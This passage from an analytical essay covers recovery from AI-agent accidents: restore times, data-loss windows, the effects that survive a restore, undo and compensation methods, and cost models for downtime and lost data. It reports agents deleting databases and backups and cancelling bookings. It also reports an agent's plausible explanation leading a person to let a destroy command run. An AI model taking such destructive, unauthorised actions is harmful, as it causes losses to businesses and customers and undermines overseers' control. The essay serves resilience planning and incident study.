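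If an RTO is the only target, staff have an incentive to skip checks. After the deletion, the bookings firm could leave out the last hour of checking and reopen at 21:30, which would reduce its recorded downtime to 5.5 hours. If staff then found at 10:00 the next morning that the copy was incomplete, they would have to take the service down and restore again, and the bookings from the 12.5 hours since reopening would be lost unless somebody merged them. Those hours would still count as time in service, so the downtime record would understate the harm to customers who relied on bad data.

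It also matters how thorough the check is. Grigorev's nightly test counts the rows in one table, which would expose an empty or unreadable copy but not a table in which every row has the wrong time.

Organisations can shorten a restore without checking less. CPMI-IOSCO's toolkit suggests an isolated recovery environment, cut off from the live systems and the internet, where one team can examine and restore backups while another investigates the cause. It also recommends emergency procedures that managers authorise in advance, with written rules on who may trigger them and what they allow.

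At the bookings firm, staff could start copying the backup to a separate server while they waited for permission to switch over. The one-hour wait would then overlap with the 2.8 hours of copying, and the service would return at 21:30 with all its checks done.

Even organisations that specialise in reliability find it difficult to meet a two-hour recovery target. The Full FX reported in *CPMI Reports Highlights "Serious" Cyber Security Concern in FMIs* that CPMI had found a few financial market infrastructures with no response plans designed to meet the target, and others whose plans fell short in extreme cyber-attack scenarios.

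### Restoring many systems at once

An agent with a token for a whole cloud account can delete many databases almost as easily as one, but staff can restore only so many at a time. Suppose they have N systems to restore, can work on k of them in parallel and need r hours for each:

time until the last system returns = (N / k) × r

With 800 systems, 20 at a time and 6 hours each, the last one returns after 40 rounds, or 240 hours. That is 10 days. The average system returns after about 5 days:

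average time = (N / k + 1) / 2 × r = 20.5 × 6 = 123 hours

If each of the 800 systems has an RTO of 6 hours, only the first 20 restored meet it. A test restore of a single system would suggest that the plan works, even though 780 systems would miss their RTO.

Atlassian's 14-day outages are a useful check on the formula. Atlassian confirms that it missed its RTO but met its RPO, which was already one hour in 2022.

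The company was well prepared for other failures. If a data centre goes down, its systems typically switch to a standby copy in one or two minutes. The standby couldn't help here because it was a synchronous replica and would have repeated the deletions. Staff also couldn't roll back whole databases, because each one held the data of many customers, most of whom were unaffected and still working. They had to extract the deleted customers' data from the backups piece by piece and insert it into a running system.

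The first method created a new site, with a new identifier, for each deleted one. Records across many products still contained the old identifier, so staff had to update large amounts of data. The process had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours per batch. The second method reused the old identifiers. It needed just over 30 steps, more of which could run in parallel, and took around 12 hours per site.

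| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 5 to 14 April | 14 to 17 April |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Hours per batch or site (r) | About 48 | About 12 |
| Sites in parallel (k), implied by the formula | About 25 | About 100 to 130 |

The last row is only an estimate from the dates, and it assumes the batches ran one after another. It suggests that both parts of the formula contributed to the gain, with r falling to a quarter of its earlier value and k rising at least fourfold.

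It also shows how hard k is to predict. Atlassian estimated that the first method would have taken three weeks for all the sites. With 25 sites restored at a time, it would have taken about 70 days, so the company must have expected to restore far more at once as its tools improved.

People can limit k as much as machines do. Atlassian needed more than 450 support engineers, working in shifts around the clock, to check restored sites. The formula also didn't apply right away, because the company had practised recovering single sites but had no process for recovering hundreds, and the first customers waited three days.

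How soon people can return to work also depends on the order in which systems are restored. The 112 sites restored by the first method were 13% of the total but had 53% of the affected users. Restoring the systems with the most users first can therefore get half the people back to work long before half the systems are running. A planner with 800 databases to restore should decide in advance which 20 go first.

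### When the agent recovers but the data doesn't

IT teams also track mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average time it takes to restore service after a failure. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to groups of AI agents that work together. MTTR-A measures how long a group takes to return to coherent work after its reasoning has drifted or its coordination has broken down. Each recovery time is the total time taken to detect the drift, choose a remedy and carry it out.

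Or tested the measure in a partly simulated system. A program searched a collection of news articles and scored how closely the best result matched the query. A score below 0.6 counted as a fault, and the program also introduced some faults at random. It then chose one of four remedies, with simulated delays for the decision and the remedy. Over 200 runs, the median recovery took 6.21 seconds, and 90% of recoveries took no more than 10.73 seconds. The medians for each remedy were:

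- **Trying the tool again:** 4.46 seconds
- **Making a new plan:** 5.94 seconds
- **Rolling back to a checkpoint:** 6.99 seconds
- **Asking a human to approve:** 12.22 seconds

The delays were simulated, so these figures don't measure how long real recoveries take. The 12 seconds for human approval is an especially doubtful estimate for a real office late in the workday.

Or also reads the results too favourably. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds, and he concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrective action. His own formula for uptime gives a very different answer:

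uptime = 6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

The system spent about 48% of its time recovering. The 8% is the paper's proven lower bound on uptime, 1 − 6.21 / 6.73, not the share of time lost.

Even an accurate MTTR-A would not measure how long damage takes to repair. Suppose the bookings firm's agent deletes the database at 16:00 and a monitor rolls the agent back to a checkpoint seven seconds later. The agent has a sensible plan again, but the database is still missing and the service does not return until 22:30.

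An agent can also do harm without any drift for a monitor to detect. Grigorev let the destroy command run because the agent's explanation seemed logical to him.

MTTR-A is more relevant to the stage in which staff stop the agent, because a quick correction leaves less time for further damage. At the pace of the script that deleted sites at Atlassian, a faulty agent would delete about four sites in six seconds and about 230 in six minutes, all of which would join the queue for restoration.

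## What remains after a successful restore

A restore can bring back every record the agent deleted and still leave customers worse off than before. Residue is the harm that remains after a successful restore. It includes the loss of data written after the recovery point, effects outside the restored system, and records that no longer match reality.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agent actions on a five-level scale of reversibility and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. The third condition is that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Good backups and the right password meet the first two conditions, but they have no effect on what outsiders have already seen.

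### Later writes that the rollback erases

Suppose the bookings firm has point-in-time recovery when its agent makes the time-zone mistake:

- **Monday, 16:00.** The agent moves 400 bookings by an hour.
- **Tuesday, 11:00.** A customer books a slot for Saturday at 14:00 and gets a confirmation email.
- **Thursday, 10:00.** Staff find the wrong times and restore the database to Monday at 15:59.
- **Saturday, 14:00.** The customer arrives, and the firm has no record of her.

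The restored database is a perfect copy of Monday's. If staff measure the data-loss window only up to the agent's action, it is one minute, which leaves out the 66 hours of writes after that action. The rollback corrects 400 bookings, but if customers make ten bookings an hour on average, it also erases 660 good ones.

If a deletion stops the service, a restore loses almost no data written after the deletion, because nobody can make a booking while the website is down.

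Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways to undo a change after someone else has worked on the same data. In the file tests, they edited a small text file as an agent might, sometimes added a later edit to represent a colleague's work, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. One method restored a saved snapshot of the whole file. Another restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.

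The last method was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. The software restores the original text where only the agent changed it, and keeps the current text where only the colleague did. If both changed the same line, the software leaves the file alone for a person to sort out.

| Later edit | Whole snapshot | Snapshot only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
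|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. These results cover 36 of the 48 observations. In the other 12, the software had no saved copy to restore, so it withheld the agent's edit.

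Overwriting a file erases whatever somebody has added to it, as expected. The tests in SQLite, a small database program, show a less obvious loss. Waghmare and Sufi created a table as the agent, added a row as a later user, and then undid the agent's work by dropping the table, which also deleted the row. The database now matched its original state, so anyone comparing the two would have judged the restore a complete success. A guard that first checked for later changes blocked the drop, which saved the row but left the agent's table in place.

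They found a different problem in Git, a version-control system. A programmer can undo a commit (a saved set of changes) with a "soft reset", which moves the branch back and leaves the files as they are. This worked for ordinary commits. When the commit had completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files, staged changes and branch position, but not the markers that record a merge in progress. A programmer who committed again would presumably create an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch.

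In another Git test, a contributor committed after the agent did. Undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's commit there, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

These tests don't measure how often undo fails in practice. Waghmare and Sufi used tiny synthetic files and databases, and they picked cases to test particular claims about undo. The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 scenarios with two sets of text each. The later edits had always finished before the undo began, so none of the tests covered a row changing between the guard's check and the restore, which could happen in a busy database.

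### Effects outside the restored system

Suppose instead that the agent wrongly cancels bookings, and that the firm's software reacts to each cancellation automatically:

- **16:00.** The agent cancels 300 bookings. The software emails the customers and refunds their payments.
- **16:10.** One customer reads her email and books with a competitor.
- **16:30.** Staff notice and begin a restore.
- **That night.** The database is back as it was at 15:59, with 300 paid bookings.

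The customers still have the emails and their money. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can unread an email. He also warns that corrupted data can set off actions in other systems, as the cancelled bookings did here. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working across many sessions, explains that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent no longer owns them once they are sent.

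Some agent software has its own rewind function, but it may restore only part of what the agent changed. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), the rewind in Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, restores only what the session manages, not external systems. ChronoMem adds rollback for an agent's long-term memory, but it doesn't try to undo effects on outside services either.

Developers also publish much less about recovery than about what their agents can do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Tool use was clearly visible in 40, monitoring records in 37, and recovery in only 2. The documents were not a random sample, and some developers may have recovery methods they haven't described publicly.

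Stopping an email before it leaves is much easier than dealing with it afterwards. If the bookings firm held every email and refund from its software for an hour, staff who noticed the mistake at 16:30 would have half an hour to cancel the first ones. But customers would also wait an hour for genuine confirmations.

### Records that no longer match the world

The world keeps changing while a system is down. Take the original accident, in which the agent deletes the bookings database at 16:00, and suppose that the firm has point-in-time recovery:

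- **17:30.** A customer who can't reach the website phones to cancel her Friday booking. An employee agrees and refunds her through the payment company's own website.
- **00:30.** The database returns, accurate to about a second before the deletion. It lists her booking as paid and due.
- **Friday.** She doesn't come, and the booking software charges her a fee for not turning up.

The restore worked as well as anyone could expect, but the database was correct for 16:00 and not for 00:30. The records miss everything that happened between the recovery point and the return of service:

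period missing from the records = data-loss window + downtime

For this restore, the gap is about 8.5 hours, nearly all of it downtime. With the nightly backup, it is 14 + 6.5 = 20.5 hours. The two measures give the length of the gap but not what happened during it. An hour with no calls is harmless, but if staff gave 50 refunds by hand in that time, sorting them out could take days. At PocketOS, for example, Stripe kept billing customers whose accounts were missing from the restored copy.

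An agent's own work can become inconsistent in the same way. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that checks three people's calendars, proposes some meeting times, then picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data turns out to be stale. The software can roll back the calendar check and run it again, but the assistant has already sent the invitations, possibly for a time that the new check rules out.

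Yang and colleagues regard rerunning the whole task as the safe option. Even after a rerun, the three people would still have the old invitations unless the assistant also cancelled them. An agent that restarts from a checkpoint can repeat an outside action, such as a payment, if its restored memory has no record of the first one.

### Undoing only the agent's changes

Selective undo reverses the agent's changes one at a time and leaves everyone else's alone. It needs a record of the values the agent overwrote. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The settings then contain only the 60, so nobody can work out the old value from them. The record also has to show whether the setting existed before, because undoing a new setting means deleting it.

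One way to guarantee such a record is to require it before an agent acts. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for several agents working at once, in which every write must register its own reverse action before it runs.

For the time-zone accident, the bookings firm would need a log of each booking's number, its old time and the time the agent gave it. A program could then check the 400 bookings and restore the old time wherever the agent's time was still there, leaving all 660 later bookings in place. If 30 customers had since moved their bookings, the program would correct 370 and list the other 30 for staff to check.

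Waghmare and Sufi tried this kind of conditional update in SQLite. It reversed the agent's change when somebody had later edited a different row, but left the later value in place when the edit was to the same row.

Checking one row at a time can miss a conflict between two rows. The customer who booked Saturday at 14:00 may have found that slot free only because the agent had moved another booking from 14:00 to 15:00. The moved booking still has the time the agent gave it, so the program puts it back at 14:00, and the firm now has two customers booked for the same slot.

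Yang and colleagues designed DART to catch this sort of dependency. It blocks a partial rollback if a later, completed step has used the result that the rollback would change. People must define in advance what each step reads and writes, and which of its effects the software may roll back. DART responds only to visible failures, such as an error message or a missing input, so somebody would still have to discover the wrong booking times first.

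Agents can't always be trusted to write their own undo instructions. Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks that involved changing an agent's own settings, tools and files. The model produced 478 changes that did what the task required, but 197 of them (41%) failed a test of whether the software could reverse them from a range of starting states.

In 143 of the 197 cases, the available undo commands were too limited. They could restore a setting, for instance, but not the order of a list of processing steps. With a larger set of commands, the model wrote working undo instructions for 142 of the 143. This is encouraging, but the tests took place in a modelled environment, so they did not include consequences such as a customer having already read an email.

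### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. The recipient ends up with two messages and may have acted on the first before the second arrived.

The standard method comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). *Sagas* proposed splitting a long database job into a series of smaller transactions, called a saga, to stop it from holding up shorter jobs. Either every transaction in the saga completes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did.

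Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the same idea to AI agents. They pair each step T with a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the first three in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

In their example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. To do this, it must have saved the confirmation numbers, the prices, the cancellation rules and deadlines, and a record of which bookings depend on which. The traveller may still have to pay cancellation fees, which are a financial residue.

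There is little evidence that this works for agents. Chang and Geng ran their experiments over six days in March 2025 on four planning problems, including one in which a family had to rearrange a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. That problem is a reasonable test of whether a system keeps track of its constraints, but it doesn't test whether an airline will issue a refund.

A saga deals with a job that visibly fails partway through. When an agent cancels 300 bookings by mistake, every step succeeds, and people realise only later that the job was wrong. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) also covers this case, using the example of a customer who returns something she bought. The sale may already have prompted the shop to order more stock and add her to its mailing list. A refund reverses neither, so the shop needs a policy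 on whether to cancel the order and whether to keep her on the list.

The shop could try to undo everything that followed from the sale, but each of those actions may have led to others, so there could be a lot to undo. Korth and colleagues instead leave the later transactions in place and compensate only for the sale. This guarantees a consistent database, but it may differ from the one that would have existed without the sale.

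For the 300 cancelled bookings, compensation might mean an apology, an offer to reinstate the booking and a new request for payment. The firm could do this only if it knew which emails and refunds the agent had caused. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that led to it, so that anyone who finds a bad record can list the effects that need compensation. Even with compensation, the customer who booked with a competitor at 16:10 might not come back.

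Compensation is harder when several agents are working, because offsetting one agent's action may disrupt what another has done since. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) discusses this problem and identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting.

No compensating action comes close to undoing some disclosures. If an agent emails customers' home addresses to a stranger, the firm can't change the addresses the way it could reset leaked passwords.

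### Rewinding, repairing and replaying

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system that could go back in time without losing the mail that had arrived since. They had human operators' mistakes in mind, such as a badly configured spam filter, but the method doesn't depend on who made the mistake. It has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the whole system, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the damage.
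2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the problem in whatever way seems best.
3. **Replay.** The software repeats everything that users and incoming mail had asked the server to do since the snapshot, this time on the repaired system.

Replay needs a log of those requests. Brown and Patterson put a program between the users and the mail server to record each request before the server handled it. The program logged what the user wanted, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the server did, because a faulty server may have done the wrong thing.

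Replay can change messages that people have already read, such as when a repaired spam filter removes a message somebody read the day before. The system therefore keeps a fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the result of the replay. If a message has changed or gone, the system puts a note of apology and explanation in the user's mailbox. It doesn't add a note for messages that newly appear, because users rarely mind those. If a user had saved a message to a folder that no longer exists, the system recreates the folder inside one called Lost&Found.

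A user may also have made decisions based on the old version. If a user deleted a message after reading text that the replay later changed, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user, who can then decide again.

When a server wrongly rejects mail, the sender normally gets a failure notice and may react to it, perhaps by phoning instead. Brown and Patterson sent a provisional notice immediately and typically delayed the final one by four hours. If the operator fixed the fault in that time, the replay delivered the message. Later replays did not deliver it, because the system had no way to determine what the sender had done in the meantime.

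The log was affordable even in 2003, when a 120-gigabyte disk could hold an estimated three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. Recovery time was more of a problem. With 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived at peak load. At that speed, replaying 66 hours of peak traffic would take about 51 hours. Ordinary traffic is lighter, so it would take less time to replay. A modern version could also be much quicker, because most of the delay came from opening and closing a connection for every request. During rewind and replay, new mail waits and users can read their mailboxes but not change them, so replay saves later writes but prolongs the disruption.

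The recording program has to be in place before the accident, and it captures only the requests that pass through it. The prototype didn't record the creation of new accounts, for example. Brown and Patterson also didn't try to unsend mail that had already gone out to the wider internet.

If the bookings firm used replay after its time-zone accident, the software would rewind to Monday at 15:59 and then process 66 hours of customers' requests again. When it reached Tuesday at 11:00, the Saturday 14:00 slot would already belong to somebody else. The software could flag the clash and send an apology, but both customers would have a confirmation email for the same slot, and one of them would need another time.

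## Putting a cost on lost data and downtime

The bookings firm would probably accept two more hours offline to recover 14 hours of data. The choice would be harder if the wait were two days, because an hour offline and an hour of lost data are different kinds of harm. Putting a price on both lets the firm compare them with each other and with the cost of better backups.

### A price for each hour

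Keeton, Santos and colleagues (2004), in *Designing for disasters*, assigned an hourly cost to both lost data and downtime. They were building software that designs backup systems, and they needed a goal it could use in calculations. They preferred to state the cost of an hour of lost updates and then minimize the total cost, because a fixed limit of 24 hours of lost updates gives no way to tell whether a 20-hour limit would be worth paying for. An instruction to back up data once a day wouldn't state a goal at all, only a method.

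Their model has two penalty rates. The outage penalty rate is what an organisation loses for each hour without service. The loss penalty rate is what it loses for each hour of updates that it can't recover. Together they give the cost of an incident:

loss = downtime × cost per hour down + data-loss window × cost per hour of lost data

An agent can also leave residue, such as refunds it shouldn't have paid. The 2004 model has no term for this, so it needs a separate one:

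loss = downtime × cost per hour down + data-loss window × cost per hour of lost data + residue

The residue is a sum of money that doesn't grow with downtime, because 300 mistaken refunds cost the same however quickly the database is restored. Lost updates are also a kind of residue, but the second term already covers them, so including them in the third would count them twice.

Planners usually choose an RPO and an RTO first and then look for a system that meets them. In Keeton and colleagues' method, the planner instead supplies the prices of lost data and downtime, and the cheapest design determines the RPO and RTO. They argue that prices are easier to get right. A manager can estimate the cost of an hour offline without knowing anything about backups, whereas choosing a sensible RTO also requires knowing what every possible system would cost and how fast it would recover. If a regulator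 demands a particular RPO or RTO, the planner can add it as a limit.

The prices are still estimates. In a 2001 survey they cite, a quarter of respondents put the cost of an outage above $250,000 an hour, and 8% put it above $1 million. They suggest business impact analysis, in which managers work out how losing each system would affect the organisation.

### Choosing a backup design

Their software adds the expected penalties to the yearly cost of the equipment and looks for the design with the lowest total. The options include tape backups at various intervals and several kinds of replica at a second site. The software also compares ways to recover, such as switching to standby machines or copying the data back to the original site. It calculates the worst-case data loss and recovery time for each design. The search takes a few seconds.

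One of their experiments can be checked by hand. A company keeps an asynchronous replica at another site, and both penalty rates are $20,000 an hour. After a disaster, the company has to copy the data back over network lines that cost $60,000 a year each. The test data, 1.36 TB, would take about 60 hours over one line, 15 hours over four and 12 hours over five. The fifth line saves three hours, worth $60,000, which roughly covers its cost. A sixth would save two hours, worth $40,000, and still cost $60,000. The software's lowest-cost design also had five lines.

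That result assumes one disaster a year, as do all their experiments. If the company expected one every ten years, each saving would be worth a tenth as much per year, and it would have little reason to rent more than one or two lines.

They also ran the software for five kinds of organisation:

| Data | Cost per hour of lost data | Cost per hour down | Cheapest design | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
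| Student accounts | $500 | $500 | Backup every 12 hours, no spare equipment | $301,000 |
| Company documents | $500,000 | $500 | Asynchronous replica, data copied back after a disaster | $426,000 |
| Online shop's web server | $500 | $500,000 | Replica updated in batches, with standby machines | $506,000 |
| Consumer bank | $50 million | $50,000 | Synchronous replica, with standby machines | $562,000 |
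| Central bank | $50 million | $5 million | Synchronous replica, with standby machines | $603,000 |

An hour offline costs the central bank 100 times as much as it costs the consumer bank, yet the same design is cheapest for both. Almost all of the $41,000 difference between their totals is the cost of the 30 seconds it takes to switch to the standby machines. A planner can therefore badly misjudge a price and still choose the right design.

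The cheapest design often still allows a lot of data loss or downtime. When data is valuable but outages are cheap, as with the company documents, the software's design allows more than 100 hours offline because standby machines would cost more than the outage. In the backup design for student accounts, the worst case is 36 hours of lost data and 42 hours offline. At $500 per hour of lost data or downtime, that comes to $39,000, or 13% of the yearly total.

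These designs are a poor guide to damage by agents. Keeton and colleagues considered only the loss of the main copy and left failures of the backup copies to future work. They also suggested treating corrupted data as if the main copy had been lost. That is reasonable if the other copy is a tape in a vault, but the two banks' synchronous replicas would repeat an agent's deletion. The formula still works for agents if the planner uses the data-loss window for an agent's action instead of the one for a fire.

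### The bookings firm's bill

Suppose that each hour of downtime costs the bookings firm $2,000, mostly because customers book elsewhere. Each hour of lost data costs it $3,000, which covers lost bookings, staff time spent rebuilding records and refunds to customers who arrive to find that the firm has never heard of them. The agent only deleted the database, so the residue term is zero. With the nightly backup, the deletion costs:

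6.5 × $2,000 + 14 × $3,000 = $55,000

Now suppose the firm has point-in-time recovery and loses five minutes of data, which is a cautious figure. If the downtime stays at 6.5 hours, the cost is:

6.5 × $2,000 + (5/60) × $3,000 = $13,250

Point-in-time recovery would save the firm $41,750 per deletion. If replaying the log kept the service down until 00:30, the two extra hours would add $4,000, bringing the total to $17,250, which is still less than a third of the cost with the nightly backup. Even if an hour of data were worth only $1,000, point-in-time recovery would save almost $14,000 at equal downtime, or almost $10,000 with the extra two hours.

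At these prices, recovering an hour of data is worth 1.5 hours offline. Staff can use this to decide how long to wait for a better copy. Suppose they have Sunday's copy and the cloud host is looking for one from Thursday, which would be 96 hours newer. The newer copy would save $288,000, so it would be worth up to 144 hours offline if staff were certain it existed. If they thought the host had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, the wait would be worth up to 14.4 hours.

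The formula also helps with mistakes that don't stop the service. After the time-zone accident, a full rollback would erase 66 hours of later writes, at a cost of $198,000. Correcting the live data would be cheaper unless each of the 400 wrong bookings cost more than $495 to fix. Even a refund and an apology for each booking would probably cost less.

### When the backups go too

An agent that holds a token for the firm's whole cloud account may be able to delete the backups as well. Suppose it does, and the newest copy outside its reach is 30 days old. With the downtime still at 6.5 hours, the firm loses:

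6.5 × $2,000 + 720 × $3,000 = $2,173,000

PocketOS appeared to be in this position in April 2026. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of roughly 30 hours. At the bookings firm's prices, that outage and a restore from a 90-day-old copy would cost $6.54 million. Once the host had recovered the newer data, the cost would fall to about $60,000, plus whatever the company had already spent on rebuilding records. An early estimate can be a hundred times too high because nobody knows yet which copies have survived.

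Before an incident, the firm doesn't know which case it will face. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that its point-in-time recovery survives a deletion and a 0.1 chance that the agent destroys the backups too. The expected loss is the average of the two costs, weighted by their chances:

0.9 × $13,250 + 0.1 × $2,173,000 = $229,225

The rarer case accounts for about 95% of this. It therefore matters far more to the firm's decisions than the ordinary case, as the effect of some possible improvements makes clear:

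| Improvement | Expected loss per deletion | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $229,225 | |
| Point-in-time recovery loses no data at all | $229,000 | $225 |
| Downtime falls by half, to 3.25 hours | $222,725 | $6,500 |
| Newest copy out of the agent's reach is 7 days old | $63,625 | $165,600 |
| Chance of losing the backups falls to 1% | $34,848 | $194,377 |

A firm that looked only at its usual recovery might spend its money on faster disks. It would save about 25 times as much by sending a backup copy to another company every week, and slightly more than that by giving the agent an access token with fewer permissions.

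The 10% chance of losing the backups is an invented figure, and a real firm would struggle to estimate its own. Each extra percentage point adds about $21,600 to the expected loss. The firm's priorities depend much less on the estimate, because losing the backups accounts for most of the expected loss unless the chance of it is below about 0.6%.

To compare these savings with a yearly bill, the firm also needs to estimate how often agents will delete its database. If it expects one deletion every ten years, a weekly copy stored elsewhere saves about $16,600 a year on average and is worth buying if it costs less than that.

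An expected loss can also make a disaster look manageable. In the calculation, one loss of $2,173,000 counts the same as 164 losses of $13,250. A firm with $1 million in the bank could pay for the small losses over many years, but the large one would close it. Such a firm has good reason to spend more on protecting its backups than it expects to save, or to insure against the worst case.

### An hour at noon and an hour at midnight

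The formula assumes that every hour costs the same. The bookings firm averages ten bookings an hour, so $3,000 an hour is $300 a booking. If it takes 18 bookings an hour between 08:00 and 20:00 and two an hour overnight, the average is still ten, but an hour of data is worth $5,400 by day and $600 by night.

The nightly backup loses six night-time hours and eight daytime ones, which cost $46,800 in total. The flat rate gave $42,000. If the cost of downtime follows the same pattern, an hour offline costs $3,600 by day and $400 by night, and the start time makes a large difference:

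| Start of a 6.5-hour outage | Flat rate | Rate that follows the bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | $13,000 | $23,400 |
| 16:00 | $13,000 | $15,400 |
| Midnight | $13,000 | $2,600 |

Agents' accidents tend to happen during office hours, when losses cost the most, so a flat rate is likely to understate the cost. The error shrinks as the data-loss window gets longer. A window of exactly 30 days includes every hour of the day equally, so the daily pattern doesn't affect its cost.

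The cost of lost data can be hardest to predict for very short windows. Keeton and colleagues put the write rate during short bursts at 3 to 10 times the long-term average. If the bookings firm lost five minutes of data written at ten times its usual rate, perhaps just after tickets for a popular event went on sale, the cost would be $2,500 instead of $250. The number of writes hardly matters for some organisations, such as central banks, where a single transfer can be worth billions of dollars.

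The cost of lost data also depends on whether anyone else has it. An hour of lost data costs the online shop in the 2004 experiments only $500 because the shop can replace the data from other sources. The bookings firm might reduce its own $3,000 cost by keeping confirmation emails and payment records where staff can search them quickly.

The age of lost data can raise or lower its cost. Many of the bookings from the past 30 days will already have taken place, so losing those records may do little harm. If half of the lost data were worthless for this reason, the cost of the rarer case would fall to about $1.09 million, which would still be 90% of the expected loss. On the other hand, staff can rebuild a day of bookings from emails more easily than a month of them, and customers who forgive one missing booking may not forgive several. Nikolovski and Mitrevski use the term "maximum tolerable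 data loss" for the most data that an organisation can tolerate losing. Beyond that point, a price per hour no longer means much.

### Harm that outlasts the outage

Downtime can also become more expensive as it goes on. In the first hour, customers of the bookings firm may simply try again later. By the sixth, many have gone to a competitor. Suppose the cost starts at $2,000 an hour and rises by $500 with each hour that passes. For an outage of D hours, the total is:

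cost of downtime = ∫₀ᴰ (2,000 + 500t) dt = 2,000D + 250D²

An outage of 6.5 hours then costs about $23,600, and one of 26 hours costs $221,000. The second outage is four times as long and would cost four times as much at a flat rate, but here it costs more than nine times as much. If the firm had to restore many systems in turn, the last ones restored would account for a large share of the total cost.

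Some costs occur all at once, when an outage exceeds the maximum tolerable downtime. Suppose that limit is 24 hours for the bookings firm, because its largest client may cancel a $400,000 contract if the service is down for longer. At the flat rate, 23 hours offline costs $46,000, while 25 hours costs $50,000 plus the contract if the client cancels. Recovering all the data after the client cancels would not restore the contract.

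Lost data can also push the firm past this limit, because work recovery counts towards it. If the service returns after 20 hours and staff need another six hours to re-enter bookings before they can serve the client properly, the interruption has lasted 26 hours. The formula adds the costs of downtime and lost data as if they were independent, but in this case they aren't. A planner could add the $400,000 whenever downtime and work recovery together exceed 24 hours.

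The permanent harm may be much worse than a lost contract. If an agent made a hospital's records unavailable for a day, staff might later restore all of them, but that would not help a patient who had received the wrong drug because a doctor couldn't check her allergies.

The loss of a Swedish television series' edit is a milder case of a missed deadline, although an AI agent may not have been responsible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet in October 2026 that an agent with access to the production server had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The backup had failed, so the team could not recover the edit.

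The broadcaster, TV4, rejects that account. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation blamed human error and found no AI involvement. TV4 has kept the details private, so its finding is hard to check. Still, the claim about an agent comes from unnamed sources, and a named TV4 executive has denied it. The incident is weak evidence about what agents do, but the costs would be the same whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

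The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the season again. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) also cited an estimate from Aftonbladet that hundreds of days of work were lost. That figure presumably adds up everyone's days, so it doesn't measure the length of the data-loss window. If 50 people lose six days each, they lose 300 days of work in less than a calendar week. For data that people create by hand, the cost per day of work may be easier to estimate than the cost per hour of elapsed time.

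According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. If the deletion had happened in the summer, the team would have had to redo its editing up to that point, but it might have finished in time. An unfinished programme costs a broadcaster little until its scheduled air date, but recreating the edit after that date cannot restore the missed premiere.

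### Whether money is the right weight

The bookings firm's prices measure only what the firm loses. A missing booking costs it $300, but a customer who has paid for flights to attend the event may lose far more. The firm could add customers' losses to its prices if it knew them. Some things customers care about are hard to price, such as whether anyone told them what had happened and let them choose what to do next.

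Another approach is to ask people which repair they would prefer. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which such an agent had done harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills then compared pairs of plans and explained their choices.

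From those explanations, the researchers identified eight attributes of a recovery plan:

- **Comprehensiveness:** how fully it deals with all the harm
- **Focus:** how well it targets the main problem without unnecessary changes
- **Likelihood of success**
- **Speed:** how quickly someone can carry out the whole plan
- **Long-term resolution:** how well it stops the same harm from happening again
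- **Side harms:** how well it avoids causing new harm
- **Communication:** how well it informs the people affected
- **Autonomy:** how far it respects their choices

In the main study, 230 people rated plans on each attribute from 1 to 5. They also said which of two plans they would want if they were in that situation. This produced judgments on 1,130 pairs.

Li and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how each rating affected people's choice of plan. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for speed raised the odds of a plan being chosen by about 29%, and one for focus raised them by about 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27%. The other five attributes, surprisingly including likelihood of success, had no clear effect overall.

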